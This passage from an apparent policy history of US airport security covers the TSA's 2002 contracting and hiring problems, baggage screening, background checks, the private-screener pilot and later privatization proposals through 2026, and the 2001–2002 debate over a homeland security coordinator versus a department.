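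The transition gave the companies unusual leverage. The government could not close the checkpoints or easily find other firms for a few months' work, and a company about to lose the business had little reason to please its customer. But a later deadline would have meant paying the same rates for more months. Poor contracting caused most of this overcharge, since the TSA could have demanded cost data in February and posted someone to watch the sign-in sheets without delaying the federal screeners.

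### The hiring contract

On 18 January 2002 the TSA asked companies to bid on recruiting its workforce but did not say how many people it needed. When bidders asked, it suggested they assume 28,000 to 50,000 or more. NCS Pearson offered to hire 30,000 screeners in 32 weeks through its existing test centers, and expected to need only about 35,000 applicants to find them. It won the contract in late February, with a ceiling of $104 million. Under the contract the TSA paid for hours worked at set rates, so Pearson bore little of the risk that the job would grow. The DHS Office of Inspector General accepted that a fixed price was not realistic while so much was unknown, but noted that this type of contract needs close government supervision.

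Within a month the TSA changed Pearson's assignment, telling it to set up temporary assessment centers within two hours' drive of the airports. Pearson eventually opened about 150. The FAA had used a similar method to recruit air marshals. Applicants who had passed an online screening took three computer tests and had an interview, and those who passed went straight on to the physical and medical tests, all in one place and on one day. This was convenient for applicants, including the screeners already working at the airports, but the TSA did not compare its cost with that of using Pearson's own centers.

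The inspector general's staff could not identify who made the decision, because managers gave many instructions orally or by email. DHS officials later said they had agreed on the change with Pearson after the company failed to attract enough candidates to its own centers while hiring for Baltimore-Washington International Airport. The Vindicator's *Contract to hire screeners adds $343 million, but why?* reported that internal documents obtained by the Washington Post conflicted with the officials' accounts.

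Pearson did not get a schedule of airports until 14 June, almost halfway through the contract, because the TSA was still deciding on checkpoint equipment and layouts. The schedule then kept changing, and the average delay was about a month per airport. Sometimes Pearson had only days to find a hotel with enough space, a high-speed data line and rooms free for as long as the TSA might need them.

One such hotel was a resort and spa in Telluride, Colorado, which became the symbol of the program's waste. Pearson's agent had looked at 13 hotels in four towns, and most could not offer the dates or the data line. The center assessed 170 people, and the TSA hired 51 of them. The invoices came to about $1.7 million, only about 0.4 percent of the $435 million that Pearson billed for all the temporary centers. The New York center cost $29.5 million. The most expensive recruits came from Topeka, Kansas,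 where four hires cost $143,432 each, including the share of general expenses that the auditors added.

By April 2002 the TSA knew that the contract might cost as much as $542 million. It doubted Pearson's estimates but neither committed enough money nor stopped the work. Instead, its program managers told the company to do whatever was necessary to meet the deadline, even outside the terms of the contract. The official changes came months later. (The auditors round the opening ceiling up to $104 million.)

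| Date | Contract ceiling | Money committed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2002 | $103 million | $44 million |
| 6 September 2002 | $154 million | $129 million |
| 30 September 2002 | $344 million | $192 million |
| 4 November 2002 | $660 million | $620 million |
| 19 December 2002 | $669 million | $669 million |
| 1 April 2003 | $741 million | $741 million |

Pearson's costs for July and August alone were more than $135 million, more than the TSA had committed for the whole contract by 6 September. The confusion also affected small suppliers. In Washington Technology's *Pay spat clouds Pearson achievement* (2003), the finance officer of a San Antonio security company said the company had guarded assessment centers from mid-July to the end of September and got a signed contract the day after it finished.

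The defense auditors found $298 million of expenses without adequate documents and declined to say whether the total was reasonable. Missing documents do not prove waste, but the TSA reviewed one subcontractor's $18 million in expenses and judged $6 million to $9 million of that wasteful and abusive. In December 2004 the TSA settled at the ceiling of $741 million, $144 million less than Pearson had invoiced.

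### Training and the rollout

The TSA allowed about five weeks to staff an airport with federal employees: two for assessing applicants, two for recruits to give notice at their old jobs and one for classroom training. Lockheed Martin's instructors taught a 44-hour basic course, a little more than the law's minimum. At the first airports, recruits practiced on real X-ray machines at checkpoints that had closed for the night. Meanwhile, over 100 Lockheed Martin teams traveled between airports, planning how to rearrange the checkpoints. A mobile force of 1,480 trained screeners, many of them supervisors, traveled to each airport as the federal staff took over.

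Baltimore-Washington was the first airport to convert, in May. By mid-July, only Louisville, Kentucky, Mobile, Alabama, and three terminals at Kennedy in New York had followed. The TSA had 2,475 passenger screeners and wanted 33,000, so it had to hire and train more than 7,600 a month until November. It also needed an estimated 21,600 people to screen checked bags.

Hiring was hardest in the big cities. A third of the candidates did not turn up for their assessments, and in New York 61 percent of those who finished the first round of tests failed it. One New York class had 127 recruits on its list, but only 63 people came, and 21 of them were not on the list. The TSA also struggled to recruit women, who made up 24 percent of those accepting jobs at specific airports. It gave up its goal of hiring equal numbers of men and women but still aimed to hire enough women to search female passengers.

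Hiring was much faster in the autumn, when the TSA and its contractors hired about 5,000 screeners a week at the peak. From February to December the agency reviewed an estimated 1.7 million applications. Pearson assessed about 328,000 people and found 129,000 qualified, and by 31 December the TSA had hired 56,267 passenger and baggage screeners. These figures are imprecise because the agency's offices and contractors kept conflicting counts.

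The TSA met the 19 November deadline for passenger screeners at the country's 429 commercial airports, apart from the five that kept private screeners under the pilot program. GAO and both inspectors general accepted this. In *Transportation Security Administration* (2003), GAO also credited the agency with an "impressive start", but for its goals, performance agreements and other management practices, not for how it had hired its screeners or controlled its contracts.

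### A new head, and a cap on staff

John Magaw, the first under secretary, lost his job in July 2002 after complaints that included slow progress toward the deadlines, according to Government Executive's *Transportation security agency's progress uneven* (2002). Congress had set a five-year term for the position, but he served less than one year. James Loy, a retired commandant of the Coast Guard, replaced him.

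The surge in screeners soon after Loy took over came largely from work already under way. The transition team, the Boeing contract and the schedule of airports all date from June, and the number of screeners had almost doubled in the month before mid-July. His predecessor's dismissal must also have shown every manager that the deadlines were serious. Loy also inherited a hiring contract that was far over its ceiling.

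Congress had meanwhile made its own deadlines harder to meet by capping the TSA at 45,000 full-time permanent employees, when the agency expected to need more than 60,000 people. So the TSA gave about 28,000 people temporary appointments, which it said did not count toward the cap. This was at odds with the stable, professional workforce that supporters of federal screeners had promised a year earlier.

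The TSA could have saved more on staff. It had announced that 20 percent of its screeners would be part-time or seasonal, which suits airports whose traffic comes in waves, but at the end of December about 2 percent were part-time.

Money also came late. In July 2002 the TSA was still waiting for Congress to pass the emergency budget that would pay for its remaining baggage machines. It had to order them by the end of September to have any chance of installing them by the end of the year, the deadline Congress had set.

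### Machines in the lobbies

The baggage deadline was the harder of the two, because the TSA could not speed up manufacturing and construction simply by hiring more people. Stefani estimated that screening every checked bag would take at least three times as much explosives-detection equipment as all the world's airports had in use. One manufacturer had been making four or five machines a month. To deliver its order by the end of September, it would have to make about 138 a month, or 28 times as many. Some early machines failed their factory tests.

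The TSA adopted a two-phase plan. In the first phase, it would put explosive detection systems in airport lobbies and fill the gaps with trace machines, which analyze a swab from a bag for explosive residue. Trace machines are smaller and easier to install but need many more staff. In the second phase, which had no date or budget, the TSA would move the detection systems onto the conveyor belts behind the check-in desks at the biggest airports. The TSA could not start with the conveyor belts. Manufacturers could not make enough detection systems in time, the lobbies did not have room for them all, and airports could not rebuild their baggage halls in a few months.

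Officials at Dallas/Fort Worth International Airport estimated what each arrangement would cost them.

| | Mostly trace machines, in lobbies | Explosive detection systems on the conveyor belts |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 1,444 | 628 |
| Labor per year | $72.3 million | $31.4 million |
| Equipment and building work | $67 million | $281 million |

The conveyor system would have cost $214 million more upfront than lobby machines but saved about $41 million a year, paying for itself in a little over five years. An airport that installed lobby machines first would pay for both systems, minus any equipment it could reuse, and for the lobby machines' larger payroll until the conveyor system was finished. Some of the models the TSA had bought were too slow to reuse in a conveyor system.

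In early 2003, nobody knew what the second phase would cost or who would pay. Some estimates for the largest airports exceeded $3 billion. Boston's estimate rose from $100 million in July 2002 to $146 million in February 2003. Congress had set aside $738 million for changes to airport buildings, but the TSA put $500 million of it into the Boeing contract. The TSA considered this proper because Boeing was making some of the changes, but the airports' associations questioned it.

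By the end of December, the TSA and its contractors had deployed an estimated 1,100 explosive detection systems and 5,000 trace machines. Mead put the cost of the baggage requirement at $1.6 billion to date. The TSA reported that it had met the deadline. Every checked bag was supposed to get some form of screening, but not every airport had its equipment. GAO later reported that explosives equipment was screening about 90 percent of checked bags. For the rest, the TSA relied on the other methods the law allowed.

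The Homeland Security Act, which Bush signed five weeks before the deadline, let the under secretary extend it to 31 December 2003 at any airport where the TSA could not install its machines in time. He had to send Congress a plan for each such airport, and the TSA had to screen bags there by other means until the machines were ready. On 23 December the TSA extended Boeing's contract, also to 31 December 2003.

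The law ended up with the deadline in the House's 2001 bill, but only for airports where the work had proved impossible to finish on time. This was probably better than giving every airport the extra year from the start, because most got their equipment sooner and the TSA had to account for each one that did not.

The deadline does not excuse the TSA's failure to make full use of the machines it already had. It had controlled them since February, but Stefani found that in May 77 percent of them averaged 750 bags a day or fewer, when they should have handled 1,250. If the TSA had used them fully, it would have learned how often they broke down and how many it needed before it bought a thousand more.

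### Screeners at work before their checks were complete

The TSA planned four background checks for each screener. Two of them, a fingerprint search for criminal records and a commercial check that included terrorist watch lists, were supposed to be complete before a recruit began training. Two slower checks of records, past employers and references would follow. The rules for private screeners required only the fingerprint check.

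The TSA did not carry out the plan. The DHS Office of Inspector General, in *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004), examined 193 cases with usable dates and found that about two-thirds of the screeners had started work before the TSA ruled on their fingerprint results. The files were too disorganized for the reviewers to draw a proper statistical sample, so that share may not hold for the whole workforce. At one airport, 12 of 13 disqualified screeners kept active badges for 89 to 255 days after the TSA rejected them.

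In February 2003 TSA staff collected more than 500 boxes of paperwork from Pearson, whose contract had ended. The boxes contained the original forms for over 20,000 screeners. Pearson had never sent these forms to the Office of Personnel Management, which was to run the most thorough of the four background checks. At the end of May, 35,480 of the 53,505 screeners then employed were still waiting for a final result on that check, and 1,015 had no final result on their fingerprint check.

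The TSA had also paid for thousands of checks on people it never hired. The inspector general put the cost at more than $7 million. The agency dismissed some screeners by mistake. It reinstated 129 of the 309 who challenged their dismissals between about March and July 2003. It had largely cleared the backlog by October 2003, after a House subcommittee set another deadline.

The rush explains why recruits reached the checkpoints before their background check results came in, since the TSA kept sending people to airports while the checks piled up. It does not explain why boxes went unopened for months or why the TSA had no list matching employees to their checks. Opponents of the old system had complained about contractors who did not check their screeners' backgrounds, and the TSA repeated part of that failure.

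### Which costs came from the deadline

The DHS Office of Inspector General would not estimate what Pearson's work should have cost, but its figures work out to about $3,000 per person assessed in the original plan (35,000 people for $104 million) and about $2,300 in practice (328,000 people for $741 million). The lower figure does not show that Pearson was efficient, because the contract also paid for other personnel services and the cost per person should have fallen as the numbers grew. But the contract grew mainly because Pearson assessed far more people than planned, rather than because a few of the assessment centers were in resorts.

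Some of the increase would have occurred on any schedule. The TSA needed almost twice as many screeners as Pearson had assumed, and its standards ruled out most applicants. At the pass rate Pearson recorded, finding 56,267 qualified people would have required about 143,000 assessments. The other 185,000 assessments went toward a reserve of about 73,000 qualified applicants for later vacancies.

The size of that reserve is harder to defend. The TSA needed some spare candidates because recruits drop out, a surplus in one city does not fill jobs in another, and the deadline made running short riskier. But the reserve was larger than the workforce, and the TSA built it under a contract that had already exceeded its ceiling. This looks more like poor planning than an unavoidable result of working quickly.

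The deadline explains much of how the work was organized. Pearson had to find 129,000 qualified people in about 13 weeks, most of them at temporary sites rented at short notice. With another year, the TSA could have settled its staffing numbers before asking for bids, then negotiated a price for a known job. It would still have needed enough contracting staff to hold Pearson to that price.

The baggage machines are the clearest case of the deadline raising costs. Even with better contracting, airports could not have had conveyor systems by December 2002, so they had to pay for a temporary arrangement and the extra staff it needed. But passengers got screening for bombs years before the largest airports could have rebuilt. Nobody put a value on that protection, so the extra cost alone does not show that Congress chose the wrong date.

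Other work also had to wait. In July 2002, GAO reported that the TSA had not yet fully taken on its duties for cargo, private aviation and transport other than air travel. Airports spent $561 million of their federal improvement grants, which also pay for runways, on security in fiscal 2002, ten times as much as the year before.

Most of the TSA's spending, however, came from hiring more screeners, paying and training them better, and having to screen every checked bag, rather than from the deadline or bad contracts. Its costs in fiscal 2002 exceeded $5.8 billion. Mead recalled that when Congress passed the law, the best guesses were that airline security cost about $1 billion a year and took 28,000 to 30,000 screeners. (GAO's earlier count was 18,000.) The TSA now had nearly 62,000.

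The passenger fee was bringing in about $1.7 billion a year. The TSA had expected another $750 million from the airlines, but by the airlines' own figures for past spending, they owed only about $300 million. To cover the next year's budget from the fee alone, the government would have had to raise it from $2.50 to almost $8 a flight. Even if the TSA had been built more slowly and with better contracts, it would have needed a large subsidy from taxpayers.

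## Whether federal screeners did better than private ones

Hollings and his allies expected federal screeners to find more weapons than the contractors had. One way to check is to run the same tests at the same airports before and after the change. Another is to compare federal and private screeners side by side, at similar airports that follow the same rules.

ATSA changed the screeners' employer, pay, training and hiring standards all at once, so a before-and-after comparison could show that the changes worked as a whole, but not that federal employment helped. Comparing federal and private screeners side by side can isolate the effect of the employer, but only if both groups have the same pay, training and procedures. Those are most of the things an employer decides, so contractors who must match the TSA in everything will probably get the same results. Supporters of contractors wanted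 to know whether firms could do better with their own methods, which the government could test only by letting firms use them.

### Before and after

The public record of screener performance before the attacks is limited because the FAA stopped releasing its test results in 1997. The TSA began its own covert tests in September 2002 and kept those results secret too.

Members of Congress learned more than the public did. In April 2004 Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, said that reports to his committee showed passenger screening was no better than 17 years earlier, according to The Washington Times (2004). In 1987, screeners missed 20 percent of test objects. The comparison may be unfair to the TSA, because well-hidden bomb parts are harder to find than the guns in a standard test. DeFazio put much of the blame on equipment, saying that screeners lacked the tools to find explosives.

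Later leaks showed higher failure rates. ABC News reported in June 2015 that undercover investigators from the DHS inspector general's office got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, or 96 percent. In November 2017 it reported a failure rate of around 80 percent in a newer round of tests. People outside the government don't know what the testers carried or how they hid it, so they can't tell whether screeners improved between the two rounds or had become worse since 1987. The leaked figures also did not separate federal checkpoints from private ones. But they are hard to reconcile with the hope in 2001 that a professional federal workforce would make checkpoints reliable.

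### The five pilot airports

The better evidence comes from the pilot program that ATSA required. Nineteen airports applied, and in June 2002 the TSA chose one from each of its five risk categories. Private screening under TSA supervision began at those five airports on 19 November 2002, the deadline for federal screeners everywhere else. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the TSA Passenger and Baggage Screening Pilot Program* (2004) provides the contract values below. The comparison airports are the ones the consultants BearingPoint and Abt Associates later used to evaluate the pilot.

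| Pilot airport | Screeners' employer | First-year contract | Some of the federal airports used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Covenant Aviation Security | $70.3 million | Newark, Boston, Chicago O'Hare |
| Kansas City | International Total Services, later FirstLine | $29.3 million | Las Vegas, Charlotte, Tampa |
| Rochester, New York | McNeil Technologies | $7.9 million | Syracuse, Buffalo |
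| Jackson Hole, Wyoming | Jackson Hole Airport Board | $3.2 million | Aspen, Key West |
| Tupelo, Mississippi | Covenant Aviation Security | about $1 million | Bemidji, Morgantown |

Private companies employed the screeners at only four of the five airports. At Jackson Hole, the airport board, a government body, employed them. San Francisco accounted for more than 60 percent of the contract money.

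The TSA did not hire BearingPoint until the autumn of 2003, when the pilot was almost a year old. The evaluation ran from 1 December 2003 to 19 March 2004, according to Government Executive's *Study fuels fight over use of private airport screeners* (2004). The consultants matched each pilot airport with five or six federal ones in the same risk category. They chose airports that were similar on 15 variables covering passenger numbers, staffing, airport layout and baggage equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Return to Private Security Screening at Airports* (May 2004). The design was sensible, but it could not make up for having only one pilot airport per category.

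Private and federal screeners had similar results. In the summary that the TSA (2004) released, none of the five airports with private screeners performed below the federal average on security, and Kansas City did better in some areas. San Francisco's screeners did about as well as federal ones, and the other three airports had too little data to tell. Private screening looked slightly cheaper at the two largest airports and more expensive at Tupelo, but costs at all five were within the margin of error of what the consultants estimated federal screening would have cost there.

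Passengers waited less at San Francisco and Kansas City than at comparable federal airports. San Francisco passengers were more satisfied than passengers elsewhere, while Kansas City passengers were less satisfied.

### How much the tests could detect

GAO told a House subcommittee in April 2004 that private and federal screeners had performed similarly in covert tests, and that both had shown weaknesses. TSA agents had run 1,164 tests at checkpoints between September 2002 and February 2004, but only 98 of them at the pilot airports, which used private screeners. They had also run 245 tests of checked-bag screening, 10 of them at pilot airports. With so few tests at pilot airports, the comparison could have missed a real difference.

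The miss rates are secret, but a hypothetical example shows how imprecise a comparison based on 98 tests is. If both groups missed 20 percent of test objects, chance alone could easily make the private screeners look 5 points better or worse, and the gap would have to exceed about 8 points to be statistically significant. With 10 baggage tests, it would have to exceed about 25 points. GAO also warned that the results did not support conclusions about airports in general, or even about the airports where the agents had tested.

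By early 2004, nearly all of the country's about 1,800 checkpoint lanes were running the software the FAA had waited for, which projected images of weapons onto X-ray images. This software provided a richer source of data, but the consultants had only a few weeks left after what the TSA counted as the first full month of data with its new library of 2,400 images, February 2004.

Clark Kent Ervin, the DHS inspector general, told the same hearing that federal and private screeners had performed "about the same, which is to say, equally poorly" in the covert tests (Ervin, 2004). He said this was to be expected because the TSA controlled so much of the contractors' hiring, deployment and training.

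### What the contractors could not change

ATSA set the contractors' hiring standards and minimum pay, but it did not specify who should recruit the screeners or decide how many there should be. The TSA chose to do both, and to control the screeners' training, so that every airport would follow the same procedures.

That choice caused some of the contractors' worst problems. When screeners left, a contractor had to wait, sometimes for months, for the TSA to open an assessment center. At San Francisco, Covenant interviewed and tested applicants itself and sent the TSA 225 people it wanted to hire, of whom only 70 (31 percent) passed the TSA's assessment. At Kansas City, FirstLine did little more than check citizenship and diplomas, and 323 of its 900 candidates (36 percent) passed. Covenant therefore gained nothing from selecting applicants more carefully. TSA headquarters refused to tell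 the contractors its assessment criteria.

Kansas City became so short of staff that the TSA sent 68 federal screeners there for two months, at a cost of more than $1 million. This complicates the pilot's best result for private screening, because Kansas City was the only airport that beat the federal average. Unusually, FirstLine also ran covert tests there from June 2003 to train its screeners. Local TSA officials gave permission after headquarters failed to answer their request, although the TSA had told contractors not to run such tests in case fake bombs caused a panic. The extra practice may explain the better performance, but the evaluation wasn't designed to test this.

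When the TSA gave screening contractors some freedom, they used it well. One hired baggage handlers to carry bags to and from the scanners, so trained screeners could spend more time screening. Another hired everyone as an ordinary screener and chose supervisors from among them after watching them work. Many airports with federal screeners, by contrast, were unhappy with the supervisors the TSA's hiring contractor had picked.

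Federal managers had much the same complaints as the contractors. GAO surveyed the 155 TSA officials who ran security at the airports, and 93 percent of those at federal airports and all five at the pilot airports wanted considerably more say over how many screeners they had. These answers suggest that central control hurt both workforces, and that the TSA could have fixed part of the problem without changing who employed the screeners.

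### The Screening Partnership Program

The opt-out took effect in November 2004, and the TSA set up the Screening Partnership Program to run it. The TSA chooses and pays the contractors. An airport trade association had expected 20 to 30 airports to pursue the option under the existing law, and perhaps 50 to 100 if Congress or the TSA addressed their concerns. Airports worried that choosing private screeners would make them liable after an attack, and some wanted to manage the contracts themselves.

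Few airports joined. By December 2012, when GAO published *Screening Partnership Program*, 29 had applied and 16 were taking part. In 2011 the TSA turned down six applicants because they had not shown that private screening would bring it a "clear and substantial advantage". ATSA had required only that private screeners be at least as good as federal ones. Since the pilot had found little difference between the two, few airports could have met the TSA's higher standard with the evidence available.

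The evidence comparing federal and private screeners remained weak. In January 2006, more than three years after the pilot began, DHS had still not finished reviewing the measures the TSA planned to use to judge contractors, according to GAO. In 2012, GAO reviewed how often screeners spotted projected images of weapons. Airports with private screeners beat the average for their category in about half the comparisons, according to Defense Daily, which is roughly what one would expect if the employer made no difference.

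### Which was cheaper

Nobody can observe what federal screening would cost at an airport with private screeners, so every cost comparison depends on an estimate. In May 2007 the TSA hired Catapult Consultants for $442,521 to compare the two systems, and in February 2008 it reported that private screening cost more. GAO objected to the accounting. According to SecurityInfoWatch, the TSA had left out workers' compensation, liability insurance and some retirement costs for federal screeners, and ignored the corporate income tax that contractors pay.

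A contractor's price includes its insurance, but the TSA's cost comparison left out what the government pays injured federal employees. Part of the contractor's price also returns to the Treasury as tax. Private screening could therefore cost taxpayers less even if it costs the TSA more. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, GAO also found that the TSA had not tested whether the differences in screeners' performance were statistically significant, and judged the study too weak to base decisions on.

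The TSA had estimated that private screening cost about 17 percent more than federal screening, but later revised the figure to 3 percent. In a March 2011 letter, which appears in LegiStorm's *TSA Screening Partnership Program*, GAO called the new comparison "a more reasonable basis" for judging costs. The revision removed most of the TSA's financial case against contractors, but it did not show that they were cheaper.

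Republicans on the House transportation committee, under John Mica of Florida, claimed in the committee's June 2011 report that private screeners under federal supervision were more efficient and cost less (HSToday's *House Committee Report Disputes TSA Findings On Private Airport Screening* (2011) covered the report's release). The report compared San Francisco, which used private screeners, with Los Angeles, where the TSA did the screening. San Francisco is a serious example because it is a large airport and its contractor had found real savings in the pilot. But the comparison had only one airport of each kind, so the committee could not separate the effect of the employer from that of the terminals, the flight schedules or the local managers.

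The TSA has had better cost data since 2013, when it began preparing annual reports that compare the actual cost of each private contract with the estimated cost of using federal screeners. GAO found in late 2015 that the agency had not shared these reports with Congress, although several committees had asked for better cost information. TSA officials said the reports were for internal use.

### How each side reads the evidence

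Supporters of federal screening point to the private system it replaced. Many screening companies had paid little and worked on month-to-month contracts, and some large airports had different companies running different checkpoints. Federal employment brought higher pay, longer training and one set of procedures. Since federal and private screeners performed about equally in the pilot, supporters conclude that returning to contractors would risk disruption for no clear benefit.

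They can also cite a Zogby poll, taken a year after the TSA took over, in which 69 percent of likely voters said that a trained federal workforce made them feel safer. A second figure, the 47 percent who would feel less safe with private companies screening bags, is weaker evidence because the question referred to companies like those from before the attacks. The pilot's contractors worked under much stricter rules than those companies had.

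The claim about turnover is harder to judge. San Francisco and Kansas City lost many screeners soon after the pilot began, and several managers at federal airports also complained of high attrition. Those complaints do not include a rate to compare with the 126 percent turnover of 1999.

Critics say the same tie proves that the employer matters less than the rules. The Bush administration partly agreed, since it listed screening as a commercial activity instead of one that only government employees could perform. The pilot gives this view some support, because private screeners with federal pay, training and procedures did about as well as federal ones in the tests available. But the contractors had to match federal pay only because Congress had created a federal workforce. The House bill of 2001 would have let the new agency set minimum pay but did not say how high, so the pilot does not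 show how well that bill would have worked.

Critics also object that the TSA regulates itself. An agency that both sets the standards and does the screening has a reason to overlook its own failures. This objection has some force, because TSA agents ran most of the covert tests, the TSA hired the consultants who compared it with its competitors, and it later kept its cost reports from Congress. But independent tests by the DHS inspector general found similar weaknesses, so the TSA's testers do not appear to have been hiding a large difference between federal and private screeners.

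Separating the regulator from the screeners would not guarantee better oversight either. The FAA was separate from the screening companies before 2001 and still failed to make them improve. The TSA let contractors overcharge it when it took over screening in 2002. Whoever employs the screeners, someone outside that organization has to test them and be free to report the results.

### The proposals of 2026

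Twenty airports now have private screeners, four more than in 2012. They include San Francisco, Kansas City, Sarasota in Florida, Atlantic City in New Jersey and small airports in Montana and Wyoming. Interest in adding more grew in 2026, mainly because of government shutdowns.

The Department of Homeland Security lost its funding in mid-February 2026, after earlier lapses in the same fiscal year. In April, Ha Nguyen McNeill, then the TSA's acting head, told a House subcommittee that TSA employees had missed nearly $1 billion in pay during the fiscal year, while private screeners had not yet missed a paycheck (The Spokesman-Review's *TSA looks to privatize amid continued funding lapse woes*). By then, President Trump had ordered the TSA to pay its staff despite the lapse. McNeill said that shutdowns had increased absences and resignations, and that training a new officer takes four to six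 months.

Contractors can keep paying their screeners for a while during a lapse in federal funding. This is a practical argument for private screening that nobody needed in 2001, and it doesn't depend on whether private screeners find more weapons than federal ones. But the TSA pays for private screening too, so a long enough lapse could also stop the contractors' staff from being paid.

The White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would require small airports to join the Screening Partnership Program, which the administration says would save $52 million. That is less than 1 percent of what the TSA spent in fiscal 2002. McNeill said the airports under consideration were in the two lowest risk categories, which were those of Jackson Hole and Tupelo in the pilot. The administration says the existing program has already saved money, but the pilot's weak evidence of savings came from the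 large airports, while Tupelo's private screeners seemed to cost more. In April the administration was still drafting the legislation the plan would need.

The TSA also tried a voluntary plan called Gold+. The agency controls the screening equipment in the existing program, but Gold+ would have let contractors buy and run it. The TSA said this would bring in new technology sooner, according to NPR's *TSA's new 'Gold+' program looks to increase private security screening at airports* (2026). Everett Kelley, president of the American Federation of Government Employees, the screeners' union, objected that the government would give up control of its most sensitive aviation security equipment. He also said contract workers would earn less than TSA officers, which would be hard to reconcile with ATSA's rule on matching pay.

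Tampa International Airport opted in to private screening, and airports in Charleston, South Carolina, and Des Moines, Iowa, took steps toward doing the same. *TSA security to be privatized at Tampa International Airport* (Skores and Luhby, 2026) cites a TSA employee who said managers had told the Tampa staff to expect the change on 31 May 2027. The screeners would have had first claim on the contractor's jobs.

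On 24 August 2026 the TSA (2026), under a new administrator, David Cummins, announced that an "evolved" Screening Partnership Program would replace Gold+. After reviewing the program's security, workforce, technology, financial and legal terms, Tampa said the same day that it would keep its federal screeners (Federal News Network's *TSA to replace ‘Gold+’ in privatization push* (2026)). The union had sued that month for records of how the TSA had developed Gold+. The agency has not explained why it dropped Gold+, as Afar's *TSA’s Plan to Privatize Security Was Quietly Canceled* noted in September, and it did not say in its announcement how the evolved program would differ from the current one.

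## A White House coordinator or a Cabinet department: the argument of 2001 and 2002

ATSA put airport screening under one agency but left most other domestic security work scattered. The Customs Service belonged to the Treasury, the Coast Guard to the Transportation Department, and the Border Patrol to the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) in the Justice Department. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disaster relief, was independent. Davis (2002), in *Organizing for Homeland Security*, counted more than 40 departments and agencies with some role in homeland security. Most people in Washington agreed that someone had to make them work together, but disagreed about whether that person should coordinate the agencies from the White House or command some of them from a new department.

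In February 2001, seven months before the attacks, the Hart-Rudman Commission, a national security panel led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, proposed a National Homeland Security Agency. It would be built around FEMA and would absorb Customs, the Border Patrol and the Coast Guard, each as a distinct service. Its head would sit in the Cabinet and need Senate confirmation. The commission thought the departments housing these three services paid them little attention and made little effort to connect their work. Gillies (2005) writes in a draft conference paper, *The Creation of the Department of Homeland Security*, that the government largely ignored the report.

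### What the executive order gave Ridge

Bush chose a coordinator. He announced the Office of Homeland Security on 20 September 2001 but did not publish its charter until 8 October, and the Congressional Research Service (2001) thought the lack of a charter had left the office's duties unclear. In the charter, *Executive Order 13228* (2001), Bush directed the office to develop a national strategy against terrorist attacks and coordinate the agencies that would carry it out. The office's work included detecting threats, dealing with state governments and reviewing agencies' budgets. The order also created a Homeland Security Council, which the President chaired.

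Tom Ridge got Cabinet rank, a deputy and about 120 staff, most of them on loan from the agencies he was supposed to coordinate. But every department kept its powers. Ridge could comment on the Customs Service's budget, but he could not move its money or give its inspectors orders. Davis called his responsibilities "minimalist" in view of the task. No statute established his job, so Bush could change or abolish it at will.

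Davis compared the order with several rival designs. The Gilmore Commission, an advisory panel on terrorism, had recommended a stronger coordinator instead of a new agency.

| Design | New operating agency | White House coordinator's budget power | Legal basis | Senate confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush's executive order | No | Slightly more than the usual adviser's | Executive order | No |
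| Gilmore Commission | No | Formal review of agencies' budgets, without a veto | Statute | Yes |
| Hart-Rudman Commission | Yes | None beyond the usual | Statute | Yes, for the agency's head |
| Lieberman's bill of October 2001 | Yes | None beyond the usual | Statute | Yes, for the department's head |

### Why the White House wanted a coordinator

Bush's aides argued that Ridge already had the authority he needed because he had direct access to the President. *The Department of Homeland Security* (Maltzman and Adams, 2003), a paper on the struggle between Bush and Congress, reports that the aides told journalists the two men met three or more times a day. An agency head who ignored Ridge would risk hearing from Bush. Davis's history of earlier coordinators gives this argument some support, since she concluded that a President's personal involvement was perhaps the most important condition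 for success. But a President can't settle every quarrel among 40 agencies, and his attention will eventually move elsewhere.

The White House also argued that a small office could work faster because it could bypass the bureaucracy immediately, while a department would need a new law and then a merger. The administration said creating a department would divert attention from the war on terrorism. The people guarding the border would also have had to reorganize the border agencies. Light recalls in *The Homeland Security Hash* that Vice President Dick Cheney dismissed the department as a "big government" approach.

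The last argument was about whether Ridge should answer to Congress. Mitch Daniels, who ran the White House budget office, said that if Ridge did, "a committee of 535 people" would conduct the war on terrorism. Daniels and his colleagues believed that national security in a crisis was the executive's job. Ridge accepted that the dispute involved the separation of powers. Members of Congress who had just voted large sums for security saw this as a reason to oppose the arrangement.

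### Why members of Congress wanted a department

On 11 October 2001, three days after the order, Senators Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, and Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a bill to create a Department of National Homeland Security. Lieberman chaired the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee. Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican, led the effort in the House. All three favored consolidation, which means moving existing agencies under one head who commands their staff and budgets. Lieberman said the head of the proposed department "would have the rank and power" to keep homeland security high on the agenda.

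The record of earlier coordinators supported them. Congress had given the White House drug policy director the power to reject an agency's drug budget as inadequate. Davis found that directors had used this power once in more than ten years, against the Defense Department in 1997, and had then negotiated. The Director of Central Intelligence was supposed to coordinate all the intelligence agencies, but the Defense Department's agencies received about 85 percent of the intelligence budget. Ridge had less legal authority over budgets than either official. These examples also weaken the case for the stronger coordinator proposed by the Gilmore Commission, whose main new power would have resembled the drug director's.

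Lieberman and his allies also wanted someone who would answer to Congress. Ernest Istook, an Oklahoma Republican, objected that Ridge had major responsibilities but was exempt from accountability. Robert Byrd, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, accused Bush of setting up "an adjunct to the real government". The critics came from both parties, so their complaint is hard to dismiss as partisan, but they were also defending their own power. Davis observed that Congress had focused largely on its own authority over laws and budgets.

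A department could not solve the whole problem either. Under the Hart-Rudman plan, the FBI and the CIA would have stayed outside the new agency. Gillies cites Brookings Institution scholars who warned that such agencies would resist following a department they saw as a competitor. On 2 May 2002, Lieberman introduced his second bill with Specter and Bob Graham, a Florida Democrat. It met this objection by proposing both a department and a National Office for Combating Terrorism in the White House. Thornberry introduced a companion bill in the House the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service.

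### The border merger that failed

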